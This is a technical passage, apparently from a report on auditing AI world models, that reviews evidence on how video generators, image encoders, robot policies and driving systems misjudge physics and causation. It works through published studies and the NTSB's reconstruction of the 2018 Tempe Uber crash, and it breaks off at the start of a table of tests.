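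LRC would transfer fairly easily. It requires access to the model and recorded observations and actions, and fleets of test vehicles already produce such recordings. Calculating it doesn't require knowing the true grip of the tyres. The probes are harder to transfer because someone has to measure independently each physical quantity that a simulator provides automatically.

Real traffic also has more than one possible future. A pedestrian at the kerb may step out or wait, and a model that gives each a realistic probability will not match the single outcome in the recording. DreamerV3's predictions vary randomly, so Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider averaged 500 rollouts for each episode. Averaging is harmless for a pendulum, whose next state is fully determined, but averaging a pedestrian who steps out with one who waits puts the pedestrian halfway into the lane. On a road, LRC would make more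 sense for the car's own motion than for other people's choices.

The auditor also has to decide how many steps to test. A planner that looks one second ahead and observes again every tenth of a second needs rollouts that stay accurate for about a second. A world model used as a simulator to certify another vehicle may have to run for minutes without correction from the real world. The TD-MPC2 model that scored 5% at 30 steps might therefore be acceptable inside a controller but useless as a simulator.

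## Video models outside the conditions they were trained on

A regulator would like to use an audit to predict where a model will fail. One way to try this is to find out what the model relies on instead of physics, then look for conditions in which that substitute gives a wrong answer. Video generators are a good place to start because researchers can train one from scratch and know exactly what was in its training data.

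### Rolling balls

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained diffusion models on simulated videos of coloured balls. Separate sets of videos showed a ball rolling at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a ball thrown sideways falling under gravity. The model received the first three frames, which were enough to work out the speed, and generated the other 29. The researchers located the balls in the generated frames, calculated their speeds and compared these with the simulator's.

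The training videos had ball radii from 0.7 to 1.5 and speeds from 1 to 4, in a scene 10 units wide. Tests outside those ranges changed the radius (to between 0.3 and 0.6 or between 1.5 and 2.0), the speed (to below 0.8 or between 4.5 and 6.0), or both.

For a single rolling ball, a model with 310 million parameters and 3 million training videos had an average speed error of 0.012 inside the training range and 0.427 outside it. The measuring method gives an error of 0.010 even on the true videos, so the model had almost no room to improve inside the range. The generated part lasts 2.9 seconds, so steady errors of these sizes would leave the ball about 0.03 units from its true position inside the range and about 1.2 units outside it.

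Larger models and more data reduced the error inside the training range but not outside it. Outside the range, a medium-sized model had an error of 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. A model with 456 million parameters did no better.

Scale did help when the test videos combined familiar objects in new ways. In a second simulator, a red ball fell and collided with four other falling objects, chosen from eight types such as jars and bars. Human judges rejected 67% of a model's videos of new combinations when it had trained on 6 combinations, and 10% when it had trained on 60. Kang and colleagues conclude that developers should add variety, not just more videos. This experiment can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of more videos, because each added combination came with another 100,000 videos.

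A cleaner experiment held the number of videos at 200,000 and left a gap in the training speeds. One model saw only balls moving at 1.0 to 1.25 or at 3.75 to 4.0. Given a ball at a speed between these ranges, it tended to generate a ball that sped up or slowed down towards one of them. A model trained with a narrower gap usually kept the right speed. In collisions, errors were small for pairs of speeds surrounded by trained pairs and large outside that region.

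The collision result matters for how a developer describes a training range. If a car was driven fast only on dry roads and slowly on wet ones, the training data include both high speeds and wet roads, but a fast drive on a wet road still lies outside the region that the training examples surround. A list of minimum and maximum values would not show this.

### Which training case counts as nearest?

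Kang's team also trained models on balls moving at speeds of 2.5 to 4.0 and tested them on slower ones. When all the training balls moved to the right, the generated balls moved too fast. When the training set also contained mirror images of the videos, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction immediately after the three frames the model was given.

The researchers explain these errors as imitation, in which the model continues a video the way the closest training case continued. Closeness must depend on more than velocity. A ball moving right at 1.0 is nearer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5, but the slow ball covers only a fiftieth of the scene's width in three frames, so its direction is hard to tell from the pictures. To predict an error of this kind, an auditor has to know which features determine similarity.

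The team tested this by making pairs of attributes conflict. They trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then gave it a blue ball, which matches one training case by colour and the other by shape. The blue ball turned into a blue square. Red squares likewise turned into balls, with no exceptions in 1,400 tests. When colour conflicted with size, the colour stayed and the size changed in all 202 tests.

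The results for all six pairs fit a single order, in which the models preserved colour most reliably, then size, then velocity, and shape least reliably. The order stayed the same when the researchers replaced the component that compresses the videos.

This is weaker evidence for a general ranking than it looks, because six comparisons with two possible results each can come out in 64 ways, 24 of which form a consistent order. The ranking may also depend on the values chosen, since the fast balls were four times as fast as the slow ones but the large balls were only twice the size of the small ones.

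Still, a ranking allows specific predictions about how a model will fail. Suppose a driving model had the same ranking and had learned from videos in which small vehicles always move fast and large ones slowly. A moped climbing a hill slowly would have the size of one group and the speed of the other. Since size ranks above velocity, the model should keep the moped small and predict that it will speed up. In a car following the moped, the model would then wrongly predict a widening gap, though whether anyone gets hurt would depend on the rest of the car. If velocity ranked above size, the model should instead keep the moped slow and predict that it will grow larger. Nobody has tested this example, and real traffic is far more varied than two kinds of ball.

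### Newer models on real experiments

Kang's models were small, and the result is from 2024. Commercial generators learn from far more varied video, so researchers have tested them on real physical events instead of cartoons.

The best-known test is Physics-IQ, which Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* They filmed 66 experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the way. A model receives one frame or up to three seconds of video, usually with a text description, and generates the next five seconds. The score combines how closely the generated video matches the real recording in where, when and how much things move, and in its pixels. They filmed every experiment twice and set the scale so that the second recording would score 100 as a prediction of the first.

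The best of eight models, a version of VideoPoet, scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora scored only 10.0, although its videos looked the most real. When another AI model had to pick out the generated video from a pair, it was right 55.6% of the time for Sora, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of Sora's low score came from camera cuts that the prompt had forbidden, which aren't physics errors.

Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physical accuracy, but with only eight models, the test could easily have missed a moderate one. Even so, a video can look convincing frame by frame and be physically impossible. In one Runway video, a burning match touches water and lights a candle that appears from nowhere. *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes errors of appearance, such as a blurred texture, from errors of dynamics,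 such as a glass that shatters before anything hits it.

In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found that 69 of the benchmark's 198 test videos had unclear or wrong descriptions and 59 showed movement unrelated to the experiment. They corrected both problems, wrote the prompts in the form each developer recommends and changed the scoring so that every video counts equally. The table shows six models' scores before and after these changes.

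| Model | Original evaluation | Corrected evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |

With better prompts, four of the fifteen pairs of models changed order. Sora 2's score more than doubled, mostly because the new prompts stopped unwanted camera movement. A regulator using the original scores would have ranked the models partly on how they handled badly written prompts.

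By then, the highest score on the original benchmark had reached 62.6, for a method that uses a latent world model to improve a video generator's physics during generation. That is much higher than 29.5, but all six models in the table still score far below what a second recording would.

Sora 2's score also fell over time. With the original prompts and the corrected recordings, a single run in October 2025 scored 40.6, while the April 2026 runs used for the main results averaged 15.7. Rädsch and colleagues checked the drop with additional runs but don't explain it. A change of that size is another reason to tie an audit to a fixed version of a model.

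Physics-IQ can't show whether Kang's result still holds. Motamed's team chose unusual scenes to make copying difficult, but the benchmark doesn't record what each model saw in training, so nobody can tell which scenes fall outside a model's training range. Zidan and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that generators capture patterns that correlate with physics but don't enforce physical laws.

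One anecdote from Motamed's team conflicts with Kang's ranking. Given a video of a red pool table, the generator Lumiere immediately turned the table green, the usual colour. This looks like the same bias towards familiar cases, but Lumiere changed the colour, the attribute that Kang's models preserved most consistently. An auditor should therefore measure the ranking on the model under test rather than rely on a published one.

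The best evidence that some video models can go beyond their training cases comes from puzzles. *ViDecide* (2026) trained video generators on videos of solved puzzles and then tested them on larger ones. Models that generate all frames together solved almost none of the larger puzzles. Models that generate each frame from the earlier ones solved 32–51%, and additional training raised this to 38–74%. In one of the games, the solutions were longer than any training video.

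Kang's models also generated all frames together, which may partly explain their failures. But the puzzle result doesn't show that a frame-by-frame model would get an unfamiliar speed right. A larger puzzle has more of the same pieces and the same rules, so it is closer to Kang's new combinations of objects, where the models did improve.

### Storms that look alike

A model's grasp of physical structure can also fail under conditions that its training data cover, if examples of those conditions are rare and look alike. Yao, Polesello and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Perception-Physics Paradox* using TC-Bench, a dataset of satellite images and measurements of tropical cyclones (called hurricanes or typhoons in some regions) from 1980 to 2024. The lower the air pressure at a cyclone's centre, the stronger the storm usually is.

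The team used frozen, general-purpose image encoders such as DINOv3 and CLIP. They asked whether the latent state $z$ contains the storm's physical state $y$ in a form that works for every strength of storm:

$$z = Ay + \epsilon$$

Here $A$ is one fixed linear map and $\epsilon$ is a remainder that has to stay small for weak and violent storms alike. If the condition holds, a single linear probe can recover the physical state everywhere. Yao and colleagues derive further requirements from it, and their alignment probing tests each one:

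- The probe should read the central pressure correctly from one image.
- The change in its reading over three hours should match the real change in pressure.
- Its readings of pressure and wind should fit together as they do in real storms.

The last requirement uses a known relation. At the same central pressure, storms near the equator tend to have stronger winds than storms further away, because the effect of the Earth's rotation is weaker there. If $\Delta V$ is the real difference in wind speed between the two groups and $\Delta\hat V$ is the difference in the probe's readings, the violation is

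$$\psi = \frac{|\Delta V - \Delta\hat V|}{\Delta V}$$

The team found violations of roughly 20% for storms with a central pressure of 980 hectopascals (hPa) or more and roughly 55% for stronger storms. If the real difference is 10 metres per second, a 20% violation means the difference in the readings is 8 metres per second, and a 55% violation means it is 4.5.

The probe's pressure errors also increased below 980 hPa, and very large errors became more common. Its errors in the three-hour pressure change rose too, with a spike below 920 hPa. These errors aren't adjusted for the size of the actual change, and pressure probably changes faster in violent storms, so part of the rise might have occurred even with a good encoder.

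Good average results can hide this because most storms are moderate. If the average error is 4 hPa on 95 of 100 test storms and 20 hPa on the other 5, the overall average is only 4.8 hPa. Yao's team therefore scores an encoder on the group of storms where it performs worst. They also balanced the numbers of moderate and intense storms in their tests, so a shortage of intense test cases doesn't explain the gap they found.

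The proposed explanation is visual saturation. Below about 980 hPa, most storms have a clear eye, and further strengthening changes the picture very little. Storms of 905 and 915 hPa can look nearly identical, so an encoder that relies on appearance gives them nearly the same latent state. The opposite mistake also occurs. In one example, the cloud expanded while the pressure stayed the same, and the estimated pressure shifted by more than 30 hPa.

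To check whether the latent states really became less varied, the researchers estimated how many independent directions they spread across:

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is the amount of variation along one direction. Four directions with equal variation give a value of 4, while variations of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.6. For DINOv3, the encoder that performed best with linear probes, this value fell by about 60% in intense storms. Some fall is expected because violent storms look more alike. But a network trained from scratch to estimate pressure from the same images made smaller errors on intense storms, so the images still contained information that the probes could not get from the frozen encoders. More flexible probes showed the same gap between moderate and intense storms.

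An ordinary test on unfamiliar data didn't reveal the problem. The encoders did well when the team trained the probe on records from all but one weather agency and tested it on the remaining one. The storms in the test occurred in a different place and were measured by a different agency, but they did not necessarily differ in strength from those in the training data. Similarly, passing tests in a new city is little evidence that a car can brake on a surface with much less grip.

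These results concern encoders of still images, not world models trained to forecast storms. Yao and colleagues prove that an encoder that accurately reads both the state and its changes, across all conditions, stays accurate after someone intervenes on the physical state. The proof covers readings of what actually happens after the intervention and involves no learned dynamics model, so it doesn't guarantee correct forecasts of the intervention's effects.

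### From a shortcut to a predicted failure

The ball and storm studies suggest a way to choose tests before a licence is granted:

1. Identify a shortcut, meaning a cue that usually goes with the physical quantity but doesn't determine it.
2. Derive conditions in which the cue and the physics disagree, and write down the size and direction of the expected error.
3. Choose control conditions that are just as unusual but in which the cue gives the right answer.
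4. Test both sets and compare the failures.

If a car's model estimates grip from the look of the road, it is likely to underestimate stopping distance on black ice, which can look like a wet road but offers far less grip. A dry road in deep shade can also look wet, so the model is likely to overestimate stopping distance there. A pale concrete road makes a suitable control because it may be as rare in the training data as black ice, but it looks dry and is dry.

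The controls are essential because models often do worse on anything unfamiliar. If the car's model fails in 12 of 20 predicted cases and 2 of 20 controls, the suspected shortcut is a good explanation. If it fails in 12 predicted cases and 11 controls, the auditor has learned only that the model handles unusual roads badly. Neither Kang's team nor Yao's carried out the whole procedure, and its use for licensing is an inference from their work.

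Nobody appears to have measured how often these predicted failures occur. Kang's 1,400 results, which had no exceptions, don't give a rate because the researchers built the training sets so that colour and shape conflicted, then derived the ranking from the results. The orbit network that seemed to fit ellipses doesn't give a rate either, because the prediction that it would have trouble with a spacecraft firing its engine is still only a prediction.

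A robot experiment suggests how uneven the results might be. In *Video Generators are Robot Policies* (2025), researchers trained a robot on a white surface and then changed the surface to black, red or blue. The robot often failed to locate small sweets precisely enough to grasp them, but the paper reports strong robustness overall, based on ten attempts per task. An auditor who had predicted that a new background would impair the robot's performance would have been right about the sweets but wrong about much of the rest. To measure how often the method predicts correctly, auditors would have to record many such predictions for many models before testing, and publish all of them, including those that proved wrong.

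## Testing what a robot's model says an action will cause

A model that judges grip by the look of the road relies on the wrong visible cue. A robot's model can also go wrong because its data is missing something. Many robots learn from recordings of people operating them. Like the drivers who slowed down in fog, these people act for reasons, and the recordings may leave out one that also affects the outcome.

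### Gentle grips and broken objects

Suppose operators use a robot arm to lift 2,000 objects, half of them fragile. They know from a packing list which ones are fragile and usually grip those gently. The difference isn't visible in the robot's camera images.

| | Gentle grip | Firm grip |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile objects | 180 of 900 broke (20%) | 40 of 100 broke (40%) |
| Sturdy objects | 1 of 100 broke (1%) | 18 of 900 broke (2%) |
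| All objects | 181 of 1,000 broke (18.1%) | 58 of 1,000 broke (5.8%) |

A firm grip doubles the risk for both kinds of object. Firm grips look safer in the bottom row because nine in ten gentle grips were on fragile objects. A model that receives the grip but not the packing list learns that firm grips are safer, and a planner that uses this model will grip everything firmly.

Applying each grip to every object shows its true effect. A gentle grip then breaks 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 1% = 10.5% of them, and a firm grip breaks 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 2% = 21%. In the recordings, the firm grip appears to lower the breakage rate by 12.3 percentage points, but it actually raises it by 10.5.

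In Pearl's notation, $\text{do}(g)$ means that someone sets the grip to $g$ regardless of what the operators would have chosen. With $f$ for the kind of object, the two calculations are

$$P(\text{broken} \mid g) = \sum_f P(f \mid g)\,P(\text{broken} \mid g, f)$$

$$P(\text{broken} \mid \text{do}(g)) = \sum_f P(f)\,P(\text{broken} \mid g, f)$$

They differ only in the share of fragile objects, which is 90% among the gentle grips on record and 50% among all objects.

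More recordings of the same kind won't help, since the model would only estimate the same 18.1% and 5.8% more precisely. Latent rollout consistency won't reveal the mistake either if the auditor calculates it on the operators' recordings, where those figures are correct. An activation intervention on the encoded grip would change the forecast in line with the model's faulty statistics.

An auditor can expose the mistake quickly with a world intervention. If the auditor chooses each grip by tossing a coin, 100 firm grips should break about 21 objects, while the model forecasts about 6. Chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large. The auditor could instead get the packing list and apply the second formula to the old recordings, but that works only if the list covers every shared cause and the operators sometimes used both grips on both kinds of object. Random trials need neither condition,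 but they cause real damage, so an auditor can't use them to test actions that could injure pedestrians.

### Scenes that look the same

A model that correctly predicts how often objects break on average still can't predict which object on the table will break. *Physically Viable World Models* (Thorpe, Tretiakov et al., 2026) argues more generally that two physical systems can look identical but respond differently to the same action. Training a model to predict camera images does little to make it distinguish such systems, so more video can improve the images it predicts without improving its predictions of what an action will cause.

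One proposal is to build a model for each question about an action, using the fewest variables needed to answer it, such as friction for a grasp or viscosity for a pour. If the model can't determine one of these variables, its output should show how the answer depends on that variable.

To support the argument, the team tested three systems on simulated scenes. GPT-5.5 received still pictures of a ball on a ramp and had to predict what the ball would do to blocks, jelly walls or a cup of water. When given little description, it sometimes predicted that the ball would miss. With a fuller description, it named the right physical effects but often predicted only that the cup might tip over, although the cup did tip over in the simulator. The video generator LTX-2 continued two similar scenes from their first frame and got the contact between objects wrong in both.

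The third test comes closest to a robot's work. A version of V-JEPA 2 that takes actions as input planned how a robot arm should push a freestanding wall, and the researchers ran the plan in a physics simulator. The plan captured the rough motion but didn't reliably produce the intended result. The planner also didn't reliably adapt when the wall was changed to concrete, because it compares predicted latent states with the goal and never calculates whether the push is strong enough. This is the paper's evidence that such models recommend infeasible actions.

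There is much less evidence that the models wrongly certify behaviour as safe. Thorpe and colleagues say in their abstract that this may happen, but no model in their experiments issues a certificate. In the nearest case, they reconstructed the scene of a truck at a flooded road from aerial images, added simulated water and found that the truck could not cross safely. They didn't ask any of the three systems whether it could. Their finding also depends on assumed values for the vehicle and terrain, and they acknowledge that water depth, current and road friction can't be determined from the images.

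If two scenes give any system exactly the same input but have different outcomes, no single definite forecast can be right for both. The paper's experiments don't show how often this matters in practice, since they cover a handful of scenes, use a simulator as the reference and report no failure rates. Some of the supposed failures may be good answers. Two jelly walls stayed upright and slid because the table had low friction, a detail missing from the prompts described in the paper. A forecast that "they might topple" is roughly what the paper recommends in that situation.

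A robot can also learn things from acting on an object that a single picture doesn't show. In another of the team's simulations, a robot makes a test pour of an unknown liquid. A search procedure then finds the viscosity that best fits how fast the glass filled and how much spilled, and the robot uses that estimate to pour half a glass. An auditor could test for this ability with objects that look the same but differ inside, such as two identical boxes with different contents. The model should forecast the same range of outcomes for both boxes until the robot has nudged or lifted one, and different outcomes afterwards.

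### What success under many changes implies

An auditor can try only a limited number of boxes, so it would help if success across a wide range of tests implied that the system had learned the right causal structure. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a result of this kind.

The agent makes one decision and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the state of the world. A tester changes the world by resetting a variable or shifting its values, for example by moving every object 5 centimetres to the left, and tells the agent which change was made. The tester may also mix changes at random with known probabilities. If the agent decides optimally under every such mixture, then for almost all environments the tester can infer from its decisions the whole causal structure behind its payoff, along with the probabilities.

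The proof looks for the mixtures at which the agent's decision switches. Suppose an inspection station labels objects "fragile" or "sturdy" and scores a point for each correct label. The tester covers the camera and announces that a fraction $p$ of the objects, picked at random, have been swapped for fragile ones. If a share $q$ of objects is normally fragile, a good station should switch its label to "fragile" when

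$$p + (1-p)\,q = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If the station switches at $p = 0.375$, then $q = 0.2$, so the tester has learned from the station's choices alone that one object in five is normally fragile. The full proof applies the same idea to every variable that affects the payoff.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable, including those it can't observe.
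- The best decision must depend on the state of the world, or the agent could ignore it.
- "Almost all" excludes finely tuned environments in which a variable affects the outcome but never the average payoff.
- The decision must not change the part of the world that determines the payoff.

The last assumption holds for the inspection station, because labeling objects doesn't change them, but not for a robot whose grip can break them. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases. *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, a follow-up listed in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), claims this extension in its title.

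Real agents aren't optimal, so a second version of the theorem allows some regret, which is the amount by which an agent's average payoff falls short of the best possible. The recovered model is then approximate and can lack weak causal links. For a regulator, this is the most serious gap. A fault that causes one crash in a million journeys hardly affects the average payoff, so an agent can have very low regret and still be wrong about the fault. The theorem also assumes that the agent copes with every change, which no finite set of tests can establish.

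### Extracting a model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the goals rather than the environment. For every goal made of up to $n$ steps in sequence, their agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. They prove that anyone who can observe how this agent responds to goals can work out how likely each action is to lead to each outcome.

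Suppose a robot sometimes lets a wet bottle slip. The auditor lets it choose between two goals for its next 100 lifts, dropping the bottle at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times, and watches which one it pursues. When $r$ is 0, the second goal is easier. As $r$ increases, a competent robot switches to the first goal near the median number of slips. If it switches at 20, the probability of a slip is about 20%.

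With $P$ for the true probability and $\hat P$ for the extracted one, the error is at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the limit on the error for a slip probability of 0.2 is about 0.06, which is accurate enough to be useful. For a hazard with a probability of 0.001, the limit is about 0.0047, nearly five times that probability, so the extracted model could put the hazard at zero without violating the theorem. To guarantee an error of no more than a tenth of the hazard's probability, the robot would need the same competence at goals with about 222,000 steps. The actual error may be much smaller than the limit, but Richens and colleagues confirm that an imperfect agent need not have learned rare outcomes at all.

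The theorem also assumes that the world is finite, has fixed rules and is fully observable by the agent, so it doesn't cover the hidden packing list. It further assumes that every state can be reached from every other. A robot can't undo an injury, so the theorem leaves out many of the outcomes that matter most for a licence. A companion theorem shows that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no world model, so success at one-step tasks reveals very little about whether an agent has one.

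The result is still valuable for auditing because the extraction procedure uses only the agent's choices. An auditor could apply it when a developer keeps the network's internal numbers secret, and wouldn't have to train a new probe for each design. A variant in the paper suits auditing better than the main theorem, which assumes the competence that an auditor is trying to check. The variant assumes only that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model of the world, and the same procedure then recovers that model, including its mistakes. The auditor can compare the recovered probabilities with measured ones.

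In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, the procedure recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. Scaling it up would be hard. A delivery robot accepts addresses as goals, so its developer would have to build a way to pose choices involving goals such as dropping more than 20 parcels.

### CausalNav's reliability certificate

Another approach is to let a controller ignore its world model when the model predicts badly. *CausalNav* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) tried this on simulated CartPole and Pendulum tasks. An ordinary controller, trained by reward, scores each action. A separate causal model represents which quantities affect which others from one moment to the next. A planner uses this model to simulate three eight-step action patterns for each possible first action, then adjusts the controller's scores.

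Three gates limit this adjustment. The reliability certificate, $\rho$, multiplies it by a number between 0 and 1:

$$\rho = \text{clip}\left(\frac{0.70 - \frac{|A|}{2}\,\bar e}{0.35},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

Here $\bar e$ is a running average of the model's one-step squared error, divided by how much the next state varies, and $|A|$ is the number of available actions. "Clip" sets negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. CartPole has two actions, so the advice gets full weight when $\bar e$ is 0.35 or less, half weight at 0.525 and no weight at 0.70 or more.

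The margin gate reduces the advice's influence when the controller already ranks one action well above the others. The agreement gate discards the advice unless the planner and the controller rank the same action highest.

CausalNav had the best average rank of ten methods across two tasks, each tested under normal and changed physics. On CartPole, when the pole was made 50% longer and 50% heavier, CausalNav averaged 367 points and the runner-up, SOMBRL, averaged 355. Under normal physics, SOMBRL was ahead, with 384 against 372. Results varied so much between training runs that neither difference means much.

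The causal model contributed nothing to these scores. The agreement gate allowed it only to reinforce the controller's existing choice, and in testing the controller always took its highest-scoring action. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad say that the ranking is not evidence for causal planning, and they attribute any CartPole difference to their controller's three-part ensemble. Three CartPole runs support this, because the certificate was zero in each but CausalNav's scores still differed from SOMBRL's by −22.5 to +156.3 points.

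The experiment can't support the paper's main lesson, that a model's accuracy doesn't predict its usefulness, because the causal model couldn't change any action. The model found 70% of the real links in CartPole, and 53% of the links it reported were real. Across ten runs, a score combining these two figures had almost no correlation with the gain over SOMBRL (−0.15). A model that can't change any action would show no such correlation however accurate it was.

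The claim that the certificate protected the Pendulum controller has a similar problem. The causal planner stayed off in all ten Pendulum runs, and the paper credits this to the certificate's measurement of prediction error. But it also describes a fixed rule that turns the planner off whenever there are more than two actions, and Pendulum had five. It reports that no causal model was trained for Pendulum, so those runs had no prediction error to measure. Turning the planner off was probably sensible, since a strong version had lowered scores by 34 to 54 points during development, but the rule came from the researchers' experience with these same two tasks.

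The certificate also stops changing early in training, before the physics changes, so it can't drop when the pole becomes heavier and a warning would be most useful. A regulator offered such a certificate should ask for trials in which conditions change after calibration, and check whether the certificate drops before control gets worse. The proof that CausalNav falls back exactly to its ordinary controller is sound, but it guarantees safety only if that controller is safe.

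### Inside robot policies

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model instead of a separate planner that uses a world model. This network turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Researchers have begun to edit the activations of these networks and watch what the robot does.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Häon, Stocking and colleagues looked for neurons associated with words such as "slow" and "low" and held them at a fixed value. On a real UR5 arm that carried a toy penguin to a basket, the "low" edit produced the lowest paths of any condition in ten attempts. Editing random neurons had little effect, and adding the word to the instruction worked less well. The "high" edit made little difference, perhaps because the arm already lifted the toy high.

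In the speed test, the "slow" edit produced the smallest predicted movements, but the arm carried out only the unedited commands, so the physical evidence covers only height. Häon and colleagues also warn that one group of neurons can combine "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", which matters if such edits are used as a safety control. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) adjusts the edits over time to balance steering against finishing the task.

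The largest of these studies, *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026), tests whether a robot responds to the objects in front of it. It records a network's activations during one task and injects them while the robot sees a different scene and has a different instruction. In simulation, the robot's movements under the model π0.5 were closer to those for the recorded task than to those for the requested one in 99.6% of comparisons, excluding near-ties. The figures for two other models were 52.1% and 57.0%.

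The researchers repeated the experiment on a real UR10e arm. Injected activations made the arm carry out the recorded task in 26 of 26 attempts in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. Without the injection, or with a random one of equal size, the arm carried out the task at most once per condition. When the researchers moved the recorded object by 10 to 15 centimetres, the injection sent the arm to the old position in all 50 attempts, even if the gripper then closed on nothing.

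The injection doesn't establish Grant and colleagues' conclusion that the network stores movements tied to fixed coordinates, which would explain why many of these models fail when an object's position changes slightly. The injection replaced the activations in layers 16 and 17 of an 18-layer action network, next to the output, throughout the task. The real-arm trials also reused the random noise from which the network generates its movements. Activations so close to the output probably amount to a recording of the movement, and replaying it sends the arm to the old place regardless of what the network normally does. Without the injection, the same arm reached for the object in its new position.

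The researchers' tests with altered instructions are more useful to an auditor, because a robot could pass a probe for understanding instructions and still do what it was told not to do. A linear probe could identify the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy in every model that takes instructions. Yet when the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 attempts. Another model, given no instruction, succeeded in 96% of attempts when the scene made the goal obvious. When the scene allowed several goals, removing the instruction cut π0.5's success rate from 92.6% to 5.8%. The models therefore do use language, but much less than the probe results suggest.

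An auditor could adapt the pedestrian test suggested for V-JEPA 2 by editing an object's encoded position early in the network, before the network converts it into a movement, and checking that the arm reaches for the edited position. Moving the real object should then shift both the encoded position and the arm. Neither result would show whether the network has learned that a firm grip breaks fragile objects, because these networks output movements, not predictions of their effects. To test that, the auditor still needs the coin toss and objects that can be broken.

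## How an internal error becomes a collision in driving

Researchers can't randomize whether a car brakes for a pedestrian, so much of the evidence about internal errors on the road comes from crash investigations. An error can lead to an injury in four steps. The car's internal state misrepresents the scene, the forecast based on that state is wrong, the car does something that would be safe only if the forecast were right, and someone gets hurt. An error can also occur later, when a car represents a hazard correctly but responds badly to it.

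In a car controlled by a single learned world model, most of the steps between an internal error and a collision would happen in unlabelled numbers. *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (Parmar, 2026) points out that errors in latent dynamics can reach a system's decisions without passing through anything a person could read. The steps are easier to follow in the best-documented crashes because those cars' software produced labelled outputs along the way.

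### Tempe, 2018: the lost tracking history

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV with an experimental Uber driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit, and there was no crosswalk at that point. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, used Uber's data to reconstruct what the system had computed.

The system was an engineered pipeline, not a single learned world model. Radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) detected objects. The software then classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", predicted its path, and planned the car's movement around it. The prediction combined a typical goal for the object's class with its earlier positions, called its tracking history. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of continuing along the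 lane. An "other" object got no goal, and the system assumed it would stay where it was.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the SUV's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above |
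| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, directly in its way |

The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored her tracking history and treated her as a new object. It then had no estimate of her speed, just as a single camera frame doesn't show the speed of the warehouse cart. A person walking at an ordinary 1.4 metres per second covers 3.5 metres in 2.5 seconds. The lanes there are about 4.1 metres wide, so a forecast that she would stay still was wrong by most of a lane's width.

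Keeping the history might not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the system had held a classification just long enough to use some history, and it still predicted that she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. A correct classification would have helped only partly, because the system was not designed to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from the measured speed of someone it had continuously classified as a pedestrian.

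The wrong forecasts then led to wrong actions. The system planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible. It then delayed braking for one second, under a feature called action suppression that Uber had added because false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres. By the end of that second, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, and in that situation the design allowed only a gradual slowdown and a warning sound. The SUV hit her at 17 metres per second (39 mph).

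A rough calculation suggests that a correct forecast 2.5 seconds before impact would have been just in time for the SUV to stop. The system could brake at up to 7 m/s², but it needed 1.4 seconds to reach that limit because its braking could increase by only 5 m/s² each second. Stopping from 20 metres per second would therefore have taken about 42 metres, ignoring other delays. The NTSB's figures put the SUV about 46 metres from the point of impact at that time.

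The SUV was only about 21 metres from the pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact. Even without action suppression, braking would have built up so slowly that the SUV would still have hit her at about 16 metres per second. Uber later let braking build up four times as fast, which by the same estimate would have cut the impact speed to about 11 metres per second. The suppression made the crash worse, but the system had already lost most of its time to brake because of its earlier forecasts.

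An internal audit would not have covered every failure. The operator, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, was looking down while a television show streamed on her phone. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving to keep the two systems' radars from interfering with each other.

### Tests that could have exposed each fault

The NTSB's description suggests a test for each fault that Uber could have carried out before using public roads:

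| Fault | Test |
|---|---|
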